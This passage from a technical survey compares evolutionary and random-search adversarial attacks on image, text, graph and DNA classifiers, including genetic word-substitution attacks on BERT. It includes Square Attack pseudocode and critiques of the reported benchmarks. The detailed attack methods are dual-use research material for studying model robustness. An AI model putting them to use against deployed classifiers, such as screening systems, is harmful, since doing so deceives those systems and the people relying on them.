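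In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tackled the harder task of making a classifier assign a chosen wrong label when each pixel could change only slightly. Their attack, GenAttack, repeats selection, crossover, mutation and projection on a population of only six candidates.

GenAttack's fitness is the logarithm of f_t, the score for the target class t, minus the logarithm of the sum of the other scores. Alzantot and colleagues found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other scores as well than to use f_t alone, and they added the logarithms to avoid numerical problems. But the scores add up to one, so the others must fall by exactly as much as the target's score rises, and any advantage over f_t alone must come from the logarithms.

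The fitness equals the log-odds of the target class, log(f_t / (1 − f_t)). The target's score is often tiny at the start of a targeted search, and log-odds give small gains there more weight. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the fitness, as much as a later rise from 0.1 to 0.53. With raw scores, the first rise would add only 0.0009, which would barely affect softmax selection at an ordinary temperature. A version of the attack in code from Huawei (2019) omits the logarithms and subtracts the other scores directly, so it loses this benefit.

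The crossover weight as printed, F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), favours the worse parent when fitness is negative. For example, if the parents have fitness values of −4 and −1, which correspond to target scores of about 0.02 and 0.27, a child takes about four-fifths of its features from the parent with fitness −4.

The text calls these weights "selection probabilities", so the program might use the softmax probabilities instead. At a temperature of 1, those would give the worse parent a weight of only 0.05. The paper does not specify which version produced the results.

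### How large the lead was

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, a black-box attack from 2017 that estimates the gradient one input value at a time. They used correctly classified images, 1,000 from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, each with a random target label.

| Data set and L∞ limit | GenAttack: success rate | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success rate | ZOO: median queries |
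|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3), 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

With six candidates per generation, 804 queries correspond to 134 generations. This was a low query count for 2018. ZOO needed more than 2,000 times as many queries as GenAttack on the two small data sets and about 236 times as many on ImageNet.

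The medians count only successful attacks. On ImageNet, GenAttack's median covers all 100 images, while ZOO's covers only the 18 on which it succeeded, presumably the easier ones, so the ratio probably understates the true gap. Excluding failures also makes GenAttack look slightly better on CIFAR-10, where 3.5% of its searches failed. Its limit there was 100,000 queries, so if every failed search ran to the limit, the failures added 3,500 queries to the average per image, more than four times the median.

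The two attacks were also designed with somewhat different aims. ZOO penalised the L2 size of the change throughout its search, while GenAttack could make any change within a set L∞ limit and stopped at its first success. Alzantot and colleagues set these limits to match ZOO's average L∞ change, which makes the comparison fairer in L∞ but not in L2.

ZOO was a weak baseline by the time the GenAttack paper appeared. Two newer attacks also estimated the gradient but needed far fewer queries than ZOO, and their query counts on the same ImageNet network were close to GenAttack's. AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, needed a median of 13,099 queries, and the attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues needed 14,737. AutoZOOM made a much larger L∞ change than GenAttack, while the Ilyas attack stayed within GenAttack's L∞ limit of 0.05 and made a slightly smaller L2 change. Ilyas and colleagues' own paper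 reports a median of 11,550 queries for the same kind of attack on the same kind of network, only 4% more than GenAttack. The two papers used different test images, so such a small difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

This narrow lead depended on two refinements to GenAttack for large images. It evolves a coarse pattern of noise that is then enlarged to the size of the photograph, and it reduces mutation when progress stalls. With only selection, crossover and mutation, GenAttack still succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images but needed a median of 97,493 queries, nearly seven times as many as the gradient-estimation method it was meant to replace.

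### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences of the time altered the image before passing it to the network. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both include rounding, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient through the whole system is useless to an attacker. Estimating the gradient from very small changes to the image has the same problem, because rounding removes most of those changes.

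GenAttack can be used without modification against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, since it needs only a score for each candidate. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 95% of the images against bit-depth reduction, with a median of 16,301 queries, and on 89% against JPEG compression, with a median of 23,822. For JPEG, Alzantot and colleagues raised the L∞ limit from 0.05 to 0.15, so that result is not directly comparable with the others. ZOO succeeded on 8% of the images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression.

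This was good evidence that a genetic algorithm works despite rounding, but weaker evidence that it handles rounding better than gradient estimation in general. Alzantot and colleagues argue that attacks which estimate gradients can't be applied directly to such systems, but they report results only for ZOO, which takes tiny steps. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues samples points around the current image. If those points are spread widely enough to cross the rounding steps, the average score over them still has a slope, even where the score itself is flat.

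The defences also did little against a white-box attacker, who, as Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge, can run the image through the rounding step as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient. GenAttack's practical advantage was that it needed no knowledge of the defence.

The GenAttack paper also tested a network trained on adversarial inputs made for other networks, a defence called ensemble adversarial training. This defence protected well against attacks copied from one network to another. GenAttack, which queried the defended network directly, succeeded on 95% of the images, compared with 6% for ZOO. It needed a median of 21,966 queries, twice as many as for the undefended network.

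### Trading strength against visibility

GenAttack accepts any change within the limit and stops as soon as the label is right. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, let the search continue in order to make the change less visible. Their fitness has two parts. As long as the network still gives the right label, the fitness is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one, and the size of the change doesn't matter. Once the label is wrong, the fitness becomes

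p₁ − p₀ − α × Z / Z_max,

where p₁ is the score of the winning wrong class, p₀ the score of the right class, Z the visibility of the change, and Z_max the largest visibility in the generation that first succeeded. A larger α gives less visible changes and lower scores for the wrong label. Chen and colleagues settled on α = 3.

They designed Z because they thought the usual distances matched human vision poorly. Z passes the change at each pixel through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. With their settings for the naked eye and changes measured from 0 to 1, increasing the change at one pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.24 to Z. Increasing it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.02, since they reasoned that a viewer can hardly tell two very strong changes apart. They justify the curve with nine example pictures. In a test on the network VGG19 with 5,000 queries, using Z instead of L2 in the fitness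 made the final change about 25% smaller, even when measured in L2.

The genetic operators differ from GenAttack's in two important ways. Mutation multiplies the existing change at a few pixels by a factor between 0 and 2, so it can strengthen or remove a change but cannot create one at an untouched pixel. The next generation is made up of the best candidates from among both the parents and their children.

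The printed fitness formula can rank a successful candidate last. With α = 3, a candidate that has just become misclassified and has the largest visible change scores about −3, while a candidate that the network still classifies correctly never scores below −1. A search that keeps only the fittest would therefore discard the successful candidate. To outrank a near miss with a fitness close to zero, a successful candidate needs a visibility below about a third of Z_max. Deb's rule, which ranks every candidate that meets the constraint above every candidate that doesn't, would avoid this problem.

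Parent selection has a related flaw. Chen and colleagues use roulette selection, but every fitness is negative before the first success, which makes the worst candidates the most likely to be chosen. Their worked example contains only positive values. Given the high success rates they report, their program probably handles both cases differently from the formulas.

In untargeted attacks on VGG19 with ImageNet images, POBA-GA reached its first success after an average of 536 queries and used 3,786 in total, with a success rate of 96%. AutoZOOM succeeded on every image, but took 1,686 queries to reach its first success and 4,647 in total. POBA-GA's final changes were about a quarter the size of AutoZOOM's in L2. Boundary, which uses only labels, made changes less than one-fortieth the size of POBA-GA's, but it took 125,000 queries and succeeded on 72% of the images.

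Chen and colleagues also ran ZOO on CIFAR-10 and report an average of 4,324 queries, while Alzantot and colleagues report a median of more than two million. Both groups attacked the network design that Carlini and Wagner had used. Chen and colleagues' attacks were untargeted and therefore easier, but a gap of almost 480 times suggests that the two groups also configured ZOO differently or counted its queries differently. Claims that a new attack is thousands of times as efficient as an old one depend heavily on how the old one was run.

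### Evolving the input to an image generator

All of these attacks on photographs add something to the pixels. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) instead evolved the input to an image generator. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. It takes a class label and a list of random numbers called a latent vector, and draws an image of that class. They searched for latent vectors that make the generator draw, for example, a 3 that the classifier labels as a 9.

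As with the CPPNs, one gene can affect the whole image, but the generator has learned from real images, so its output should look like a member of the class. The latent vectors had 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, compared with 784 and 3,072 pixel values. The algorithm is conventional, with tournaments of three candidates, two-point crossover and normally distributed mutations. The images have no original, so they fall outside any norm ball. Whether an image counts as a classifier error depends on whether a person would agree with the label given to the generator.

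Nesmachnow and Toutouh tested two fitness functions. The first is one minus the highest class score, so it rewards low confidence in the top class. The second rewards a small gap between the top two scores and, separately, a low score for the intended class, but it still gives doubt a higher fitness than confident error. For example, an image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with a score of 0.99 gets a fitness of at most about 1.03, while a tie between the intended class and a wrong one at 0.5 each gets 1.5.

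The second function did better, with what the paper calls success rates of 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. These are shares of all the images the search generated, including many similar ones from successive generations of the same run. GenAttack's 96.5% on CIFAR-10 is the share of starting photographs for which its search found an adversarial version, so the lower rate doesn't mean a weaker attack.

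The rates also depend on the generator. If it produces an ambiguous 3, the classifier may be right to label it as another digit. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that a person could classify all the images correctly, but they don't describe testing this with viewers, and there were 1.5 million images for MNIST alone. One check would be to sample latent vectors at random and count how many of the resulting images the classifier already gets wrong.

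They compared the genetic algorithm with a simpler search that mutates one latent vector at a time and starts again from a new one when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations, the simpler search found 410,017 misclassified images on MNIST and the genetic algorithm found 523,273, or 28% more. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was 36%. The genetic algorithm found more for every class, although on two of the ten digits the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The two methods differ in population, selection and crossover, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from combining parents.

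## Text, graphs and DNA, where inputs change only in jumps (2016–2026)

A search over pixels can change a value slightly and check whether the score changes, but the smallest possible change to a sentence, graph or DNA sequence replaces a whole word, adds or removes a link, or swaps one DNA letter for another. Around 2016, researchers were already using genetic search on such inputs, against classifiers that separate malicious computer files from harmless ones. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe discrete inputs as well suited to evolutionary methods, with operators designed for the way the input is represented.

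### Slopes between valid inputs

A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. The rest of the network is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can compute the gradient g, which describes how the score changes with each of these numbers. But a small step along the gradient ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker can still estimate the effect of replacing one word with another as g · (e′ − e), where e and e′ are the embeddings of the old and new words. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant over the distance between the two embeddings, which isn't small.

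Graphs also change only in jumps, because each possible link is either absent (0) or present (1). A graph neural network might classify research papers by topic, using their text and the citations that link them, and an attacker tries to cause errors by adding or removing links. Suppose the attacker's score changes by −a + 2a², where a is the value of one link. The slope at a = 0 is −1, which suggests that adding the link would lower the score, but adding it raises the score by 1. Two links can also interact. If the score is a + b − 3ab, adding either link alone raises it from 0 to 1, but adding both lowers it to −1.

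In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects in CoraML, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers, and found several cases of each for every node they examined. They don't report what share of all link changes behave this way.

A genetic algorithm needs no gradient, but the children it produces must be valid inputs. This is harder to ensure for text than for images, because a pixel that has changed too much can be set back to the limit, while an ungrammatical sentence has no obvious nearest grammatical one. These attacks therefore use mutations that produce only valid inputs, or an encoding in which every child is valid.

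### Replacing words

In the same year as GenAttack, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a genetic attack on text. Its mutation operator works as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding space and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. List its eight nearest neighbours and drop any beyond a set distance. The embeddings are adjusted beforehand so that neighbours tend to be synonyms.
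3. Use a language model to rank the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and keep the best four.
4. Query the classifier with each of the four and keep the one that most raises the score of the target label.

Each call to this mutation runs a small search that uses up to four queries, so the changes are far from random. The population holds 60 texts and the algorithm runs for at most 20 generations, so an attack can use about 5,000 queries even if the program never scores the same text twice.

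Crossover takes each word from one parent or the other at random. Every replacement swaps one word for one word, so the parents' words line up by position and the child has the same length as the original. The child may still be a poor sentence, because the language model checked each replacement only in the parent it came from. If the original says "quick meals", one parent may have "fast meals" and the other "quick food", and their child can then say "fast food", which means something else.

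Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, using only texts that the networks classified correctly. The first task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review, and it succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The second task was textual entailment, which means classifying whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change up to a quarter of the words in the second sentence, and it succeeded 70% of the time. Those sentences averaged nine words, so the limit usually allowed only two replacements.

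A greedy baseline that applied the mutation operator repeatedly to a single review succeeded 52% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues credit the population for the difference. But the baseline chose its words at random, kept every change and failed once it had used up its 20% allowance, so it probably made far fewer queries than the genetic algorithm. A stronger test would let a greedy search look for the words that most affect the model's prediction.

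Readers can see any change to a text, so the attack depends on them agreeing that the meaning is the same. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, so the paper somewhat understates the difference by calling it small.

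Alzantot and colleagues then added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 in the training set and trained a new network. It classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no harder to attack.

### Search methods under equal constraints

Yoo, Morris and colleagues argued in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) that most papers on text attacks had introduced a new search method together with new constraints on which replacements were allowed. Looser constraints make any search more successful, so they separated the two with *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that stores the search method, the source of replacement words and the constraints as independent parts. The library's version of the 2018 genetic attack combines its search method with six separate constraints on what it may change.

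Yoo and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with several alternatives. Greedy search tries every allowed replacement for every word, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts at each step. A method that takes less computation first ranks the words by how much the score changes when each is deleted, then replaces them in that order. Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, crosses each text with its own best earlier version and with the best text found by the whole population. For the genetic algorithm, Yoo and colleagues kept the population size and generation limit from 2018 but rejected children that broke the constraints. After 20 failed attempts at a valid child, the program copied one of the parents.

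The table shows how attacks using synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet performed against BERT, a pretrained language network. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Yelp reviews (long) | Film reviews (short) | Entailment (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3%; 238 | 54.0%; 40 | 46.7%; 30 |
| Greedy | 63.2%; 1,480 | 59.4%; 69 | 49.6%; 19 |
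| Beam search, b = 8 | 67.3%; 9,674 | 65.8%; 303 | 52.6%; 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1%; 8,257 | 65.6%; 1,063 | 52.2%; 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%; 28,971 | 65.4%; 2,078 | 51.9%; 975 |

The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of network, dataset and replacement rule, and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues also state that it often does worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed. Their results support the claim about speed, since the genetic algorithm needed roughly 3 to 15 times as many queries as greedy search. But its success rate was slightly higher than greedy search's in 10 of the 15 cases. Greedy search did better in five of the six comparisons on long Yelp reviews, where it checks every word while the genetic algorithm picks a few at random.

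Beam search also keeps a population but never combines two members. Widening the beam from one text to eight raised the success rate in every case, by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points, so keeping several candidates helps. The comparison casts doubt on the benefit of crossing them. Particle swarm optimisation complicates this conclusion because it does cross its members and had the highest success rate on Yelp, though it used about three times as many queries as the beam search in the table. Yoo and colleagues also left the genetic algorithm at its 2018 settings, and a larger population or more generations might have suited the longer texts better.

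They suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular, which means that a replacement adds less once others have been made. Greedy search does well on such problems, and using a population to search for unusual combinations helps little.

Access to the gradient made little difference. Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by the size of their gradients, but rankings made by deleting or masking words did at least as well in 12 of the 15 cases.

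The rule for which replacement words were allowed affected the success rate much more than the search method did. Greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded 39.5% of the time when replacements had to be close neighbours in the embedding space, and 93.2% of the time when they came from HowNet, a database of word meanings. A text attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacements it was allowed to make.

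### Rewiring a graph

The genetic algorithm did much better on graphs. An earlier genetic attack on graphs had lost to gradient-based methods, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues aimed to show that this was due to poor design. Their attack, EvA, stores each candidate as a list of links to add or remove. The CoraML graph has about 3.9 million possible links, so this list is far shorter than a table with a zero or one for every possible link.

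The encoding also keeps every child within the permitted number of flips, because all lists have the same length and crossover joins segments from two parents' lists without changing that length. A child that inherits the same link twice makes fewer changes. Mutation replaces an entry with a new link, and at least one end of that link must be a node under attack that the network still classifies correctly.

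Some of the tests also limited how many links any one node could gain, and crossover can produce children that break this limit. EvA repairs them by ranking their links by how often each occurs in the current population, then adding the links in that order wherever the limit allows. A link that many good candidates share is probably useful, so this ranking replaces the one a gradient would otherwise provide.

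The main comparison was with PRBCD, a gradient-based attack with white-box access. It treats each link as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, and then converts the numbers back into whole links. A standard graph network classified 81.1% of the CoraML test papers correctly. With a budget equal to 10% of the links that touch those papers, PRBCD reduced this to 58.5% and EvA to 42.0%. When the number of links each node could gain was limited, EvA reduced accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for a version of PRBCD made for that limit. Across all experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average over the best previous attack.

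Much of EvA's improvement over its genetic predecessor comes from its choice of fitness. The older attack used cross-entropy, a standard training measure that keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so the search can waste flips on papers that the network already misclassifies. EvA uses accuracy itself, which a genetic algorithm can optimize directly even though it has no useful gradient. At the 10% budget, the basic algorithm with cross-entropy left accuracy at 76.9%. Improving only the mutation lowered it to 68.8%, changing only the fitness lowered it to 48.3%, and doing both lowered it to 42.0%.

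Accuracy works as a fitness score only when the search attacks many nodes at once. For a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so all failed candidates score the same and the genetic algorithm does no better than random search. EvA therefore uses a margin-based score for single nodes. It did better than PRBCD when the attacker could flip two or more links, but worse when the attacker could flip only one. With up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 CoraML nodes and EvA on 2. These results fit the argument about interactions, since a gradient measures the effect of each flip separately.

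EvA needs far more evaluations than PRBCD. Its usual settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 generations mean 512,000 altered graphs per attack, while PRBCD takes 600 steps. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate many graphs in one pass and report competitive results within a minute of computing time on a medium-sized graph. They also found that PRBCD gained little from more steps or memory, so extra computation alone wouldn't have closed its gap with EvA. They acknowledge that the attack would be much less practical for an outsider who had to send half a million queries to someone else's system.

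The size of EvA's lead also depends on which attack it is compared with. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) tested attacks on a network called ElasticGNN, using two other datasets and one to five flips. PRBCD had an average rank of 5.4, behind two other gradient-based attacks, FGA (1.7) and PGD (3.1). The conditions differ from those of the CoraML test, but the results show that PRBCD isn't always the strongest gradient-based attack. EvA also wasn't compared with a greedy or beam search that had accuracy as its objective, and that comparison would isolate the value of crossover.

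EvA's clearest advantage is with goals that have no convenient gradient. Conformal prediction, for example, ranks scores and cuts them off at a threshold to produce a set of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. EvA could make these sets miss the right label more often by using the miss rate as its fitness.

### A few letters of DNA

DNA is written in four letters, so each position in a sequence has only three possible replacements. In *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025), a post that grew out of a weekend hackathon, Krishnan and Rangarajan attacked a classifier that predicts whether a stretch of 300 letters is a promoter, a region that helps switch a gene on. The classifier is built on DNABERT-2, a network trained on the DNA of many species.

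The genetic algorithm favours candidates with few substitutions and allows only mutations that keep the sequence biologically plausible. Two or three substitutions were often enough, and success rates ranged from 20% to 50% depending on the target and the round. These rates include cases where the classifier's confidence fell sharply but its label stayed the same, so the misclassification rate may be lower.

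The search space is small enough to check part of this result directly. A sequence of 300 letters has 900 variants with one substitution and 403,650 with two, before plausibility rules exclude any. Scoring all of them for a sample of sequences would show how many successful one- and two-letter changes the genetic algorithm missed. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models* (2024) had already tested DNABERT-2 by enumerating single-letter changes.

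Validity is also harder to judge in DNA than in text. Volunteers can read an altered film review, but nobody can tell by looking whether an altered promoter still works. Krishnan and Rangarajan assume that it does and acknowledge that their plausibility rules don't guarantee it. If a substitution did disable the promoter, the classifier's changed answer would be correct.

They also retrained the classifier on the sequences they found. Each round added 25 to 60 sequences, less than 0.2% of the training set, and updated only the small final part of the classifier. The attack's success rate rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on unaltered sequences stayed above 90%. Some of the weakness probably survives such training. *Adversarial Genomic Sequences Could Evade Biosecurity Screening*, a later study of promoter classification, reports that ten rounds reduced the success rate from about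 40–45% to about 20–30%.

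## Gradient estimates and random search as rivals (2017–2026)

Images, unlike text or DNA, can be changed by any amount, so black-box search on them has two alternatives to a genetic algorithm. One is to estimate the gradient from queries to the model and follow the estimate. The other is to change a single candidate at random and keep each change that raises the score. Both are simpler than a genetic algorithm, so using a population and crossover is justified only if it takes fewer queries or succeeds where the simpler methods fail.

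### One value at a time

ZOO, the attack that GenAttack beat by such a wide margin, measures each slope directly. To find how the score f changes with input value i, it raises that value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and computes

[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of one in value i and zero everywhere else. This takes two queries per value. Inception v3 reads images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colours, or 268,203 values, so Alzantot and colleagues put the price of one full gradient at 536,406 queries. That is 48 times the median cost of a complete GenAttack search on the same network.

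ZOO uses only two queries per step because it updates one randomly chosen value at a time instead of estimating the full gradient. It also searches a smaller version of the image and favours the values that seem to matter most. Even so, it used a median of 2.6 million queries on Inception v3, enough to estimate fewer than five full gradients.

### Random directions

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues changes every value at once. It uses a natural evolution strategy (NES), which multiplies each random normal vector u by the score f(x + σu) and averages the results. Divided by σ, this average estimates the gradient of a smoothed score,

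Φ(x) = E[f(x + σu)],

which is the mean of f over a cloud of points around x.

To see why, write the mean as an integral over the points z = x + σu, with the density p of the cloud as the weight:

Φ(x) = ∫ f(z) p(z − x) dz.

The image x now appears only in p, so differentiating Φ means differentiating p and leaving f alone. For a normal density with standard deviation σ, the slope of p(z − x) with respect to x is p(z − x) × (z − x)/σ². Since z − x = σu, this gives

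∇Φ(x) = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ.

The attack draws the vectors in pairs, u and −u, so that the part of the score shared by both points cancels out. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step according to the sign of the gradient estimate, with some momentum from earlier steps, and projects the result back into the norm ball.

Ilyas and colleagues support the method with a bound on how well random samples preserve the gradient's length. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs doesn't depend on its length, so the number of signs the estimate gets right matters more. In the linear example with 3,072 weights of equal size, 25 pairs (50 queries) give the right sign for about 53.6% of the values, compared with 50% by chance. Moving every value by ε in the estimated direction then achieves 7% of the largest possible shift. Simple Monte Carlo needed 500,000 queries to reach 9%.

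Flipping one sign at a time starts more slowly than using random directions but eventually overtakes it. It achieves less than 2% of the maximum shift in the score after 50 queries but all of it after 3,073, whereas a single NES estimate from about as many queries achieves roughly half. Random directions therefore suit an attacker who needs only a modest shift, as in many untargeted attacks.

### When the score moves in steps

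The derivation does not require f to have a gradient. If a score is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, its slope is zero on both sides, so the true gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. The smoothed score rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its slope is 0.24/σ at a distance σ below the threshold.

This weakens one of the main arguments for GenAttack, that gradient estimators can't be applied directly to defences that round the image. The argument may hold well enough for ZOO in practice. The bit-depth defence that Alzantot and colleagues tested removes three of the eight bits in each colour value, leaving rounding thresholds about 0.031 apart. If ZOO moves one value up and down by, say, 0.0001, it crosses a threshold less than once in 150 tries. The rest of the time, it measures a slope of exactly zero.

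NES changes all 268,203 values at once. Roith and colleagues ran it with σ = 0.001, which would move about 6,800 values across a threshold in every query if the values are spread evenly between thresholds. The scores would then nearly always differ, but each estimate would contain information only about the values near a threshold. A larger σ would move more values across a threshold but blur the score more. The GenAttack tests of these defences didn't include NES.

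Ilyas and colleagues had already followed an estimated gradient on an objective that changes only in steps. In their label-only attack, the classifier returns only a ranked list of labels. They make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the target label's rank over the copies. If only the top label is visible, they count how many copies receive the target label. The average changes smoothly as the image changes, so NES can estimate its gradient.

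The search begins with a picture of the target class, because the target label has no rank unless it appears in the list. It then alternates between moving the picture towards the original and raising the label's average rank. Each gradient estimate uses many averages, and each average takes many queries, which helps to explain the median of 2.7 million queries. Gradient estimation can therefore work when the score changes in steps, but the number of queries needed depends on how wide the steps are and how much of the score they hide.

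The width of the noise also matters when the attack changes only one pixel. Roith and colleagues let the pixel's position vary continuously from 0 to 1 across the image and rounded it to the nearest valid position. In an image 224 pixels wide, each column takes up 0.0045 of that range. With σ = 0.001, fewer than one sample in five would land in a different column, so the samples would give NES little information about where to move the pixel. On Inception v3, NES changed the label for 2.5% of the images, while differential evolution, the method behind the original one-pixel attack, changed it for 7.1%.

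Random scores cause a different problem, because one lucky score can make any method that keeps the best candidate so far hold on to a poor one. NES is less vulnerable because it already averages over many noisy samples. Alzantot and colleagues also tested GenAttack against a defence that drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same input gets a different score each time. They queried each candidate 32 times and averaged the results. GenAttack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ limit of 0.15, but its median of 5,888 evaluations required 188,416 queries.

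### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with both the gradient estimate and the population. Their attack is a random search in which every proposal repaints a square. In its L∞ version, with limit r and the margin J (the highest wrong score minus the right one), it works as follows:

```
input: original x, limit r, query budget N, starting share p

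x' ← x plus vertical stripes one pixel wide,
     with each colour channel at +r or −r at random
best ← J(x')
while queries remain:
    if the model misclassifies x': return x'
    h ← side of a square covering a share p of the image
    y ← x' with an h × h square at a random position,
        where each colour channel is +r or −r from x
    clip y to valid pixel values
    if J(y) > best: x' ← y and best ← J(y)
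    halve p if the schedule says so
return x', marked as a failure
```

The user has to choose only the starting value of p. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If p starts at 5% on a 224 × 224 pixel image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3.

The linear example shows why large squares help at first and small ones later. When the signs are random, flipping one raises the score by 2εm half the time, so the average gain per query is εm. Flipping 100 signs at once typically moves the score up or down by about 20εm, and keeping only the improvements gives an average gain of 8εm. But once 55% of the signs are right, flipping 100 helps less than one time in seven, and flipping 1,000 almost never helps.

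Successful L∞ changes usually move nearly every pixel by the full limit, so the attack doesn't test smaller changes. Its squares also exploit the particular sensitivity of convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image, to patches of a single colour and fine stripes. Under an L2 limit, a larger change in one place requires a smaller change elsewhere, so the attack picks two windows, erases the change in one and strengthens the change in the other.

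Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth score approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof requires the random updates to have some overlap with every possible direction. Single-coloured squares don't meet this condition, because a square with an even side has no overlap with a fine chessboard pattern. The guarantee therefore covers only a variant of the attack, and even that variant may stop at a local optimum.

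Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, the best previous L∞ attack. SignHunter tests changes of +ε and −ε on a coarse grid and then refines the grid. Roith and colleagues collected the following figures from their own runs and from other papers. The figures are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

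| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6%; 1,388 | 0.2%; 1,044 | 0.1%; 729 |
| CMA-ES on a coarse grid | 0.8%; 630 | 0.0%; 270 | 0.1%; 219 |
| (1+1) strategy on a coarse grid | 2.7%; 510 | 0.4%; 218 | 0.0%; 67 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471 | 0.1%; 129 | 0.3%; 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197 | 0.0%; 73 | 0.0%; 31 |

The same collection lists an average of 16,800 queries for ZOO on Inception v3. That exceeds the budget of 10,000, so the ZOO figure must come from a run without that limit.

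Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Untargeted attacks at this limit are easy enough that comparing them tests the starting pattern as well as the search method.

Square Attack also did well in a much harder test, a public challenge to fool a digit classifier trained on adversarial inputs, with an L∞ limit of 0.3. Ordinary projected gradient descent, with full access to the network, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 89.62%. Square Attack, with 50 restarts and up to a million queries per image, reduced it to 88.25%. A specialised white-box attack did slightly better, at 88.0%. Random search can find adversarial inputs that a standard gradient attack misses, an advantage that supporters of genetic algorithms also claim for their method.

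### One candidate or twenty-five

If a single candidate can do this well, it is unclear what a population adds. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) tested this in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* by comparing a (1+1) strategy, NES with a population of one, and CMA-ES with a population of 25. Each search was allowed 10,000 queries and evolved a 32 × 32 grid of colours, which was enlarged to the size of the image. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50.

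| Search | Untargeted, limit 0.05 | Untargeted, limit 0.01 | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy | 70.7% | 22.1% | 6.2% |
| NES, one sample | 89.8% | 35.7% | 4.2% |
| CMA-ES, 25 candidates | 99.9% | 83.5% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES did best by a wide margin, especially on the harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its population may have explored the search space better, but they leave confirmation to future work.

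The experiment can't settle the question because the two single-candidate methods had other handicaps. NES with one sample has no opposite sample to subtract. The fitness in the untargeted test is never negative, so unless the program subtracts a baseline, every step follows the random direction drawn, whether or not it helped. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by pairing each sample with its opposite.

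The (1+1) strategy seems to have got stuck. Its successful untargeted attacks at the 0.05 limit took an average of 88.5 queries, but 29% of the attacks had not succeeded after 10,000. The settings may explain this. Every search started from random numbers with a standard deviation of one and clipped them to ±0.05, which puts 96% of the values at the limit. If the program stored the unclipped numbers, most small mutations would not have changed the image.

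A better choice of mutation removes most of the gap. The (1+1) strategy in Roith and colleagues' collection draws its steps from a Cauchy distribution, which produces many small steps and a few very large ones. With the same limit and budget as Qiu and colleagues' version, it failed on only 0.4% of the images for ResNet-50, and it used fewer queries on average than CMA-ES. But it did poorly on targeted attacks, so a population may still be useful for those.

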